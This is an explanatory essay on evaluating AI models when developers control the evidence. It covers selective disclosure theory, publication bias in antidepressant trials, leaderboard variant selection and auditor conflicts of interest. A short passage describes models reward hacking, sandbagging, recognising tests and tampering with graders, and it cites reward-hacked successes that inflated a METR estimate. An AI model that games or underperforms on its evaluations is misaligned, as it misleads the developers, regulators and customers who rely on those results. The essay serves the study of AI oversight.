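# Independent evaluation when the evaluated party controls the decisive evidence

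## What it means to control the decisive evidence

AI evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a system, regulators to decide whether to allow it, and customers to decide whether to buy it. Much of the evidence comes through the company that built the system, and some of it is the system's own behavior. An honest, competent evaluator can still reach the wrong answer because a party with a stake in the result chose what the evaluator saw.

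Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to release it. The company is the *evaluated party*. The *evaluator* is whoever judges the model, which may be a team within the company, an outside laboratory or another program. The *decision-maker* acts on that judgement, and may be the company's release committee or a hospital that is thinking of buying the product. The *decisive evidence* is whatever evidence would change the decision if it came out differently.

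One organisation can hold several of these roles. According to BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, the party that owns the thing being examined may also measure it and commission the examination. AI developers often fill all three roles at once.

### The vocabulary of a release

A *model* is a trained neural network, the part of a chatbot or coding assistant that turns an input into an output. Engineers save copies of it during training, called *checkpoints*, and two checkpoints of what a company markets as one model can behave differently. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The *grader*, which applies the rule, can be a person, a few lines of code that compare an answer with a reference answer, or a second model. Systems that act over many steps also need a *harness*, which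 OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines as the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around the model.

The company often publishes a *system card* with a new release, a report that includes evaluation results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that it can be hard to tell how the company arrived at those results. Some of the results come from *third-party evaluators*, outside organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology.

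*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes *evaluation*, which measures the properties of a system or a company, from *verification*, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. Outside evaluators also receive a good deal of information that they neither evaluate nor verify. When a company tells them that the test version matches the release version and they take its word, they are relying on a *company representation*.

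### Two kinds of independence

Professional codes for auditors define independence in terms of people and money, and treat it as something an auditor either has or lacks. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this leaves out the separate question of whether the audited party could have altered the evidence unnoticed. *Evaluator independence* is the evaluator's freedom from the evaluated party's money, authority and favour. *Evidence independence* is the degree to which the evaluated party could not have selected, altered or fabricated the evidence undetected.

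An evaluator can take no money from a company and still depend on it for evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside laboratories, including METR. METR discloses that it gets subsidised use of AI companies' products but says it takes no other payment from them, NPR reported. Yet under the agreements, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI picks the staff whom Apollo may interview and can withhold information from it on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Transluce, another of the four, sees only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but these details are terms of access, not opinions.

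An evaluator can also lack independence without controlling the decisive evidence. Suppose an employee reports her company's score on a public benchmark, for a model whose weights anyone can download. She is not independent, but a stranger can rerun the benchmark over a weekend, so a false score would not last long. She still chooses which benchmark to report, however.

Deep access does not guarantee strong evidence. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to some of its staff and systems, sees far more than an outsider does, but much of that may be logs that the company's own software wrote. Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same point about access to a model's weights and internals, which provides only weak evidence if nobody can vouch for the records. They add that an authentic log can still stop halfway through a run, in which case it is sound evidence only about the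 part it covers.

### The company and the model as evaluated parties

A company controls evidence through contracts, schedules, record-keeping and permission to publish, mostly before the test starts or after it ends. The model has only its own behaviour during the test and whatever files and tools the harness lets it reach, but these can be enough to control the decisive evidence.

OpenAI's list of hazards includes *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its capability score through a shortcut in the task or the scorer, and *sandbagging*, in which it lowers its score by deliberately doing worse than it could. Both are harder to rule out when a model has *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognizes it is being tested. Some agents have even tampered with the grader.

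The two evaluated parties, the company and its model, may have different aims. A company that hides a bad result knows the result, but a model that games its test misleads the company as well as outsiders. A developer can therefore publish a false system card in good faith, and an outside evaluator can endorse it even when the developer cooperates generously.

### The chain from appointment to publication

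Seven steps separate the decision to hold an evaluation from the sentence a regulator reads, and the evaluated party may control any of them.

Control begins with choosing the evaluator, because whoever chooses can pick a lenient one or set terms that limit what a strict one can find. NPR reported that no law requires developers to use third-party evaluators, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

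The company also chooses which system the evaluators test. It can hand over an early checkpoint, or a version with safeguards that some customers will not get. OpenAI states in its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Access to the launch candidates matters most, because findings about an early checkpoint apply to the product only if nothing relevant changed in between, and usually only the company knows whether anything did.

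Control over the time and computing power available for a test also gives the evaluated party control over the score, because a test with too little of either tends to understate a dangerous capability. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its work to fit. According to SecureBio's own disclosure, quoted by NPR, it got four. Under the operating standard that SecureBio follows, 20 business days or more are often necessary. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the computing budget in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance rose by up to 59%, and OpenAI notes that it was still rising at the top of the range.

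The fourth kind of control is over recording. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that the evidence behind an audit of an AI agent usually consists of logs, traces and self-reports that the agent, its provider or its host could change. A party with this control can edit or delete records or, less noticeably, never turn logging on.

Grading turns the record into a result. METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a human would need. A first count of successes gave about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and without them the estimate from the same runs fell to about 6 hours. A party that controlled the grading could have reported whichever figure suited it without fabricating anything.

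The sixth step is selection, when somebody decides which runs and tests go into the report. The last step is publication. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish. METR, the only evaluator on the top tier, doesn't need approval. Anthropic can require METR to redact material in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

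Each step relies on the ones before it, so careful work at one step does not repair a fault at an earlier one. For example, careful grading does not correct a log that was doctored before the grader received it.

### Deception, bias and omission

Some of these practices are deceptive, as when a company sees a failure, understands it and reports a pass. But results can also be distorted without anyone lying. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest, in which developers optimise for speed and market position while judging whether their own systems are too risky to release, and safety teams come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. They also cite research on groupthink, where members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together, so everyone in the team may believe the result they publish.

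A company can also control evidence by leaving it out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety information should be kept from the public because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing and training. Those are real reasons, but a company with something to hide could also give them, and a reader who sees only the omission cannot tell which case applies.

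The distinction between honest error and deception matters most for choosing a remedy. A second reviewer catches honest error fairly well, but ruling out deception takes much more. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit assurance, the highest of which would rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

### What a suppressed failure does to a pass

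A hypothetical example helps quantify the damage. Suppose that 20% of models like the one up for release are unsafe, and that a test flags 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. If the company reports a pass, how likely is the model to be unsafe?

Take 1,000 such models, 200 unsafe and 800 safe. Of the unsafe ones, 160 fail the test and 40 pass. Of the safe ones, 80 fail and 720 pass. That makes 760 passes, 40 of them for unsafe models:

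P(unsafe | pass) = 40 / (40 + 720) = 5.3%

An honestly reported pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 5.3%. Suppose companies instead report half of all failures as passes, for safe and unsafe models alike. Of the 160 unsafe models that failed, 80 are now reported as passing, as are 40 of the 80 safe models that failed. That makes 120 unsafe models among 880 reported passes, or 13.6%. If companies report every failure as a pass, all 1,000 models pass and 200 of them are unsafe. The chance that a passing model is unsafe is then 20%, the same as before testing, so a pass carries no information.

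| Failures reported as passes | Unsafe models with a pass | Safe models with a pass | Chance that a model with a pass is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Half | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

A better test does not solve this problem. If the evaluator has a perfect test, which flags every unsafe model and no safe one, but companies suppress half the failures, 100 unsafe models pass along with all 800 safe ones. The chance that a passing model is unsafe is then 11.1%, about twice the figure for the mediocre test with honest reporting.

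The figures above hold only if the company turns failures into reported passes, for instance by swapping the checkpoint or changing the grading. If it instead says nothing after a failure, a model with a reported pass still has only a 5.3% chance of being unsafe. Silence then indicates a failure, and 160 of the 240 models that failed, or two in three, are unsafe. A decision-maker can draw that inference only if she knows that the company ran the test, because companies that never ran it are also silent.

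A company may also discard a failure because it sincerely thinks the test was wrong, since tests do contain faulty tasks and unfair scoring. If it could spot false alarms perfectly and discarded only those, 40 of the 840 passing models would be unsafe, or 4.8%, slightly better than if it reported everything. The outsider can't tell this company from one that discards whatever results it dislikes, because both report a pass.

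### Why companies still test themselves

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing remains inside the companies, and there are decent reasons for this. In-house teams can test throughout training and fix a weakness before release, while outsiders typically arrive for the last two weeks. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the AI developers' own industry body, argues that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems that outsiders can complement but not replace. The Forum has an interest in that conclusion, but NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, also found internal evaluations more mature than independent ones at the time.

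To replicate a result, an outside assessor may also need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a lot of computing time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that full replication may be infeasible where it would expose trade secrets or infrastructure that the company cannot share securely. Giving more people access to an unreleased model also increases the risk that it will leak.

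However, NTIA noted that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and concluded that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough. Forcing companies to publish their internal tests might not help much either. A software trade group told the agency that firms would respond by testing less thoroughly and finding fewer problems. The group has an interest in saying this, but the warning is plausible. Engineers who test a half-trained model for their own use mostly want to know what is wrong with it, and their incentive changes once they have to use the same result to persuade a regulator or a customer.

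## Withheld and selected results

*Selective disclosure* means showing favourable results and withholding others. A company does this when it hides one bad result, or when it runs a test many times and reports only the best score. Staying silent after a failed test helps the company only if its audience doesn't guess the reason. In the early 1980s, economists showed that an audience would infer that unfavourable results were being withheld under certain assumptions, but AI evaluation mostly fails to meet them.

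### Why silence ought to fail

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Each box holds from 0 to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to the label, but he can be vague. If the label says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. The seller expects this, so he writes down the true number.

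In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He suggested that such models could also describe a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator.

Suppose that the quality of AI models runs evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it, and buyers value a silent company at the average of all silent companies. If everyone is silent, that average is 50. A company with a score of 80 loses 30 points by staying silent, so it discloses, and so does every other company above 50. The remaining silent companies average 25, so those above 25 disclose too. The average halves each round, and after ten rounds only companies below 0.1 are still silent. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it requires a law against lying but not one that compels disclosure.

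Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. In Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a company at the cut-off T does equally well by disclosing at cost c or staying silent. On the 0 to 100 scale, silent companies average T/2, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c. A cost of 10 points therefore keeps every company below 20 silent, and at 50 points no company discloses. For an AI developer, the cost could include giving away trade secrets in a full report.

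A more serious problem is that the buyer has to know what the seller holds. Milgrom points out that his result in effect assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody outside an AI company can verify that. Milgrom also studied a buyer who has time for only a few results. The seller shows his best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. That inference works as long as the buyer knows how many results exist. If a mediocre model's scores on 30 tests scatter evenly between 0 and 100, its three best will be around 97, 94 and 90. A reader who doesn't know about the other 27 tests will think the model is outstanding.

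### When there may be nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to release. One answer, given in Smith's notes, is that a manager may have no information and cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no information.

Let quality run evenly from 0 to 1, and let q be the probability that a company holds a test result. A company with a result discloses it if the result is better than the value that the audience puts on silence. Call that value T. The silent companies are of two kinds. Those without a result make up a share 1 − q of all companies, and their average quality is 1/2. Those hiding a result below T make up a share qT, and their average quality is T/2. The value of silence is the average over both groups:

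T = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qT × T/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0

Its positive root is T = [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)] / q. Since q = (1 − √(1 − q)) × (1 + √(1 − q)), a factor cancels, which leaves

T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

The same algebra shows that the silent companies make up a share √(1 − q) of all companies.

| Chance that a company holds a result (q) | Cut-off for disclosure (T) | Silent companies, as a share of all | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
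|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of all companies hold results (q = 0.5), 41% of those companies withhold them, and the audience rates a withholding company with a quality of 0.1 at 0.41. Withholding declines slowly as q rises. Even when 99 in 100 companies hold a result, one in eleven of them withholds it. Companies with no result are also underrated. Their average quality is 0.5, but at q = 0.9 the audience rates them at 0.24.

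Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, lets investors sometimes find out whether a firm has received information, and shows that the cut-off for disclosure falls steadily as this becomes more likely. This matters for remedies because an audience can put pressure on a company to disclose a result just by knowing that it exists.

Real managers are somewhat more forthcoming than these models predict. Smith cites research finding that the models could not account for how often firms volunteer bad forecasts. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news, whereas managers in the models care only about the immediate price. An AI company that expects to face the same regulator every few months has similar reasons to be candid, so the cut-offs above probably overstate how much such a company would conceal.

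### Choosing not to find out

A rule requiring companies to disclose every result they hold would stop those with bad results from passing as untested, but companies could respond by testing less. The option to withhold a bad result is part of what makes a test worth paying for. Suppose disclosure is mandatory and the audience can see who has tested. The audience then values an untested company at 0.5. A tested company gets its true score, which also averages 0.5, so on average it has paid for a test and gained nothing. If disclosure is voluntary and q is 0.5, a company that tests and publishes only good news gets 0.59 on average, while one that never tests gets 0.41.

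The incentive to stay ignorant is stronger when the decision is a yes or a no. In the earlier hypothetical, 20% of models were unsafe and 24% failed the test. If a regulator permits release whenever the chance that a model is unsafe is below 25%, an untested model can be released. Testing can only hurt the company's chances of approval, because a failure would raise the estimate to 67% and block the release, while a pass would only permit what the regulator already allowed. So a company that cares only about approval does not test. The software trade group that warned NTIA about forced publication described much the same response.

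Companies have other reasons to test, since faults are cheaper to fix before release. But those reasons favour informal checks that produce no result anyone would have to disclose. The straightforward remedy is to make the test itself compulsory, or to treat an untested model as having failed.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Drug regulation has produced an unusually good measurement of selective disclosure. To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's files therefore include failed trials as well as successful ones, and anyone can compare them with what doctors read in journals.

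Psychologists had worried for decades that published studies differed from unpublished ones. In 1979 Robert Rosenthal named this the *file drawer problem* (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). In his worst case, journals publish only the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance, while the rest stay in researchers' drawers.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with the matching publications. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critique of the research on these drugs. Of the 74 trials, 23 were never published. Brain Blogger's *Publication Bias in Reporting Drug Efficacy* (2008) reports that 94% of the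 51 published trials looked positive. That is about 48 trials, of which the FDA had judged at most 37 positive, so about 11 trials were published as positive even though the FDA had not judged them positive.

Doctors who relied on the journals saw positive results in almost every trial, although only about half of all the trials were positive. The drugs also looked more effective than they were. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the same data, found that the effect in the FDA files was smaller than the published effect for all 12 drugs, by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% for nefazodone.

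After the period this study covered, trials had to be registered in advance (from 2005), and a 2007 US law required companies to report their results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Journals reported all 15 positive trials in agreement with the FDA, and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). The newer drugs' effect was 0.24 standard deviations in the FDA files and 0.29 in the journals, an inflation of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

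The new rules may not explain all of this. The newer trials were also about three times as large (a median of 440 patients against 148), and a company may find a large trial harder to leave unpublished. Four drugs is also a small sample. Of the 30 trials the study lists, 22 have a number in a public registry, and all 22 were published in a journal. Six of the eight without a number were not published, and all six were negative. Unregistered trials may be older, so this is weak evidence that registration gets results published.

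Registering a trial did not guarantee that its published results were right. Two registered trials of desvenlafaxine appeared in print with statistically significant results, although the FDA had found that the drug did not significantly outperform placebo on the main outcome in either.

### The best of 27

AI developers can select results much faster than drug companies can. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model.

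Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on 2 million of these contests and found that developers could test several private variants of a model at once and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

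A developer can gain this way even if all 27 variants are equally good, because each measured score is the true score plus some noise from the luck of the votes. If the noise follows a bell curve, and Φ(x) is the share of that curve below x standard deviations, then the chance that the noise in all 27 scores is below x is Φ(x) raised to the 27th power. That chance is one half when Φ(x) is 0.975, at x = 1.95. So half the time, the best of the 27 scores will exceed the true score by at least 1.95 standard deviations. The average excess is slightly higher, at 2.0.

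| Equally good variants tested | Average inflation of the best score, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

To see how much noise affects scores, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation of the noise was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would typically score about 22 points above their average.

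Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, so the experiment had shown only ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since noise of that size can easily produce a 17-point gap. But ordinary noise is enough to inflate the result when a developer picks the best of several scores.

The operator estimated a much smaller effect, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Dividing 11 by 2.25 implies noise of about 5 points, half of what Cohere's experiment suggests. Noise halves when the number of votes quadruples, so both figures could be right if the scores were based on different numbers of votes. The larger claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are less reliable. In one passage it reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that *The Leaderboard Illusion* chose the spread of scores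 in its simulation, which is a fair objection because the spread determines the size of the gain.

Arena also argued that it is good to help developers find their best model, but the two sides are partly discussing different cases. When variants differ in quality, choosing the top scorer selects for both quality and luck. Singh and colleagues tested two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about twice what noise alone would typically produce, so some of it is probably real. If the true differences between variants are as large as the noise, on average half of the winner's lead disappears when new voters judge the model.

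They also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say a few favoured companies had an undisclosed privilege. Arena answers that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had helped Cohere evaluate nine such models. Even if Arena is right, someone who looked up a score could not tell whether it was the only one or the best of 27.

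Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three. By the table above, that cap would cut the inflation to less than half of what 27 variants allow. Arena chose to collect fresh votes instead. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results with the developer privately. If the developer releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

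New votes correct inflation that comes from luck, because nobody used them to select the model. If Arena pools 2,000 new votes with 3,000 from the selection stage, three-fifths of the inflation remains, whereas discarding the old votes would remove it at once. New votes don't help if the variant that won differs from the one customers receive. That problem requires proof of which system the voters saw.

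### Testing until the model passes

Selection does even more damage to a safety test with a pass mark. The hypothetical test from the previous section flags 80% of unsafe models, so it passes an unsafe model one time in five. Suppose the company may repeat the test and report the first pass, and that the attempts are independent. With three attempts allowed, 49% of unsafe models get a pass, and with ten, 89% do. Nearly every safe model passes too. Before testing, a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. After a reported pass, that chance is 5.3% if the company was allowed one attempt, 11% if it was allowed three, and 18% if it was allowed ten.

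Selective reporting does less damage when the company repeats one test on one model, because the results tend to agree. The damage grows when the company changes something between attempts, such as the prompt or the checkpoint. The change may have fixed the fault, or it may have produced a version that still has the fault but happens to pass this particular test, and the reported pass looks the same in both cases.

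A *stopping rule* deals with this by setting, before the first run, how many attempts there will be and when testing ends. Arena has such a rule for public models. Once a test begins, nobody can pause or end it, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete. But the developer of an unreleased model can withdraw it at any time, presumably including when the votes start to look bad.

### Registering tests and reporting every run

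A fixed stopping rule is useful only if outsiders can check that the company kept to it, so someone has to record it where the company cannot quietly revise it. One way is a register of tests, where the company files an entry before the first run naming the model version, the test, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. If no result follows, anyone can see that it is missing. In Dye's terms, the audience now knows that the company holds a result, so it can no longer be mistaken for a company that has not run the test.

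The desvenlafaxine trials show that a company can still misreport the outcome of a test it has registered. A precise register entry makes this easier to catch if somebody compares it with the report. Turner and colleagues could do so because the FDA had its own analysis of every trial. An AI register would need a similar independent copy of the results.

Registration is also weaker for software, because an AI company can often run a benchmark privately in an afternoon and register it only once it knows that the model will pass. A drug company cannot rehearse a trial this way, since a trial takes hundreds of patients and usually leaves traces in many hospitals. Registration therefore constrains an AI company much more when an outside evaluator holds the test questions and the company has never seen them.

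A duty to report every run would in principle cover rehearsals too, but the company decides what counts as a run. An honest engineer discards attempts in which the software crashes or a server times out. Other exclusions are matters of judgement, such as METR's decision to stop counting reward hacking as success, which roughly halved its estimate for GPT-5.4. Nobody can avoid such judgements, but a company can write down its exclusion rules before it knows how they will affect the result, and publish the result with and without the excluded runs.

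A developer may test a model automatically thousands of times during training, and an order to publish everything would make the important results hard to find and discourage some of the testing. It makes more sense to require publication only of the tests used to decide whether to release the model. The regulator or the customer should list those tests, since a developer could leave off any it expected its model to fail.

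### How much to read into a gap

These measures make gaps in the evidence visible, and a decision-maker then has to decide what to infer from them. A court draws an *adverse inference* when it assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. In unravelling, the audience takes the same inference to its limit and assumes the worst about everyone who is silent.

Dye's model suggests that suspicion should grow with the probability that a result exists. If only half of all companies would have run a given test, silence should lower the estimate modestly, from 0.5 to 0.41. If a register shows that the company ran the test but disclosed no result, hardly any innocent explanations are left, and the decision-maker can reasonably treat the company's model as having failed.

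A company may have an innocent reason for withholding a result. The result may contain details that would help an attacker, or a contract may forbid its release. The company can still state that the result exists and why it is withholding it, and can show it in confidence to an outsider who is free to say whether the reason is valid.

*No news is good news*, a model of disclosure under the risk of lawsuits, finds that this risk can make the market less suspicious of silence. Hiding bad news is dangerous when it may come out anyway, so a silent firm is less likely to be hiding something. By the same logic, customers should worry more about silence from a company whose failures would probably never become public.

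Readers also have to be able to notice that something is missing, and in most reports on AI evaluations they can't. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 such reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the evaluation, from 0 (nothing) through 1 (minimal) to 2 (comprehensive). The average over nine items was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 on what access they had, and 0.15 on how they were chosen and paid. These scores measure how much context the reports gave, so they can't be used to work out how many bad results the companies withheld.

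Staufer and colleagues propose a standard template in which every report fills in the same items. Under their scoring, a report would get full marks for the item on outside review if it disclosed that there had been none and justified this. A template makes blanks easy to notice. In a 200-page free-form report, a reader would notice an omission only if she already knew what should be there.

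## Who chooses, pays and oversees the evaluator

The 20 reports examined in *Audit Cards* gave hardly any information about how companies had chosen and paid their evaluators. In most fields that use outside auditors, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no market in which the audited company did not hire the auditor directly. An auditor in this position can be biased towards the client without taking a bribe, and often without noticing.

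### Influence without bribery

US law requires publicly traded companies to hire and pay outside accountants to audit their books. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) examined this system in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose accounts the audit firm Arthur Andersen had approved.

Moore and colleagues start with auditors' dependence on repeat business. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so an auditor who writes one puts future fees at risk. Some audit firms also charge little for the first audits, hoping to earn more from the client later, and there is some evidence that this makes them more willing to give in to the client. Studies have not consistently found that large firms resist this pressure better, although they can afford to lose any one client, and a partner's career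 can still depend on a single account. Moore and colleagues concede that the evidence on hiring and firing is only indirect.

By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, so an auditor who upset a client could lose much more than the audit fee. Researchers disagree about whether this other income biased audits. Auditors also often went to work for companies they had audited, and the hope of such a job could give them a reason to please the client.

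AI evaluators can lose access as well as money, so even those who work for free have a reason to avoid displeasing the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to see the next model, and may avoid findings that would put that cooperation at risk.

A company can also shop for a lenient evaluator, which distorts results even if no evaluator changes its findings to please a client. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical, that 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe. Half of all evaluators flag 90% of unsafe models, the other half flag 50%, and both kinds wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If a lottery assigns the evaluators, 60 unsafe models and 720 safe ones pass, so 7.7% of passing models are unsafe. If every company picks a lenient evaluator, 100 unsafe models pass, and 12.2% of passing models are unsafe. The strict evaluators also run out of work,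 so the pool of evaluators gets worse over time.

### Bias that the auditor cannot see

Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception among auditors, although economists have usually assumed that an auditor decides whether to be honest or to collude. People who want to reach a particular conclusion, including professionals, notice the evidence for it and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports later experiments in which affiliation with an interested party shifted people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' public statements matched their private judgements, so they apparently believed their own biased assessments.

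Small concessions can also add up. Moore and colleagues offer a hypothesis about Enron in which an auditor first allows a practice at the edge of the rules. A year later the client goes slightly further, and the auditor can't object without admitting that she should have objected before. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are hiding the practice together. AI developers release models every few months, so an evaluator could make the same series of concessions much faster.

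People are also more willing to approve somebody else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This is a problem when evaluators review a developer's own risk report, as METR has done several times for Anthropic. An evaluator could reduce the effect by writing down her own estimate of the risk before reading the developer's.

If the bias is unconscious, investigators will rarely find proof of it. When US regulators held hearings on auditors' consulting work in 2000, the industry replied that nobody had shown that this work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues compare this to asking for proof that smoking caused a particular patient's cancer. Penalties for fraud do little to prevent such bias, since an auditor who thinks she is being fair doesn't expect to be punished.

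### Ratings that borrowers pay for

The effect of payment is easier to see in credit ratings, because two agencies often rate the same company. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings of an agency paid by borrowers with those of an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

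Different methods could explain a gap between the agencies, but they do not obviously explain why the gap grows with the money involved. Companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive but weaker evidence than an experiment.

Another 2011 study they cite, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams at a single credit rating agency. One team rated complex bundles of debt for paying clients, and the other monitored those ratings afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and differences between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so the agency had better information than its paid ratings reflected.

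### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

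The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees ($480), well below the cost of taking the measurements properly, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of them.

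Working with the regulator, they changed the system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days after the original visit. Auditors knew how likely a check was but weren't told in advance when one would happen.

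In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of that year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at a sample of the plants still under the old system, which could be compared directly with what auditors had reported. The first three rows below cover eight air and water pollutants and are derived from the study's regression estimates. The last two cover only particulate matter, the dust and soot from chimneys.

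| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, on re-measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Excess compliance reported by auditors, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, on re-measurement | 19% | 14% |

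Auditors under the old system seem to have chosen numbers that would attract no attention. They put almost three-quarters of particulate readings just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, presumably because inventing an unremarkable figure was cheaper than taking a real measurement.

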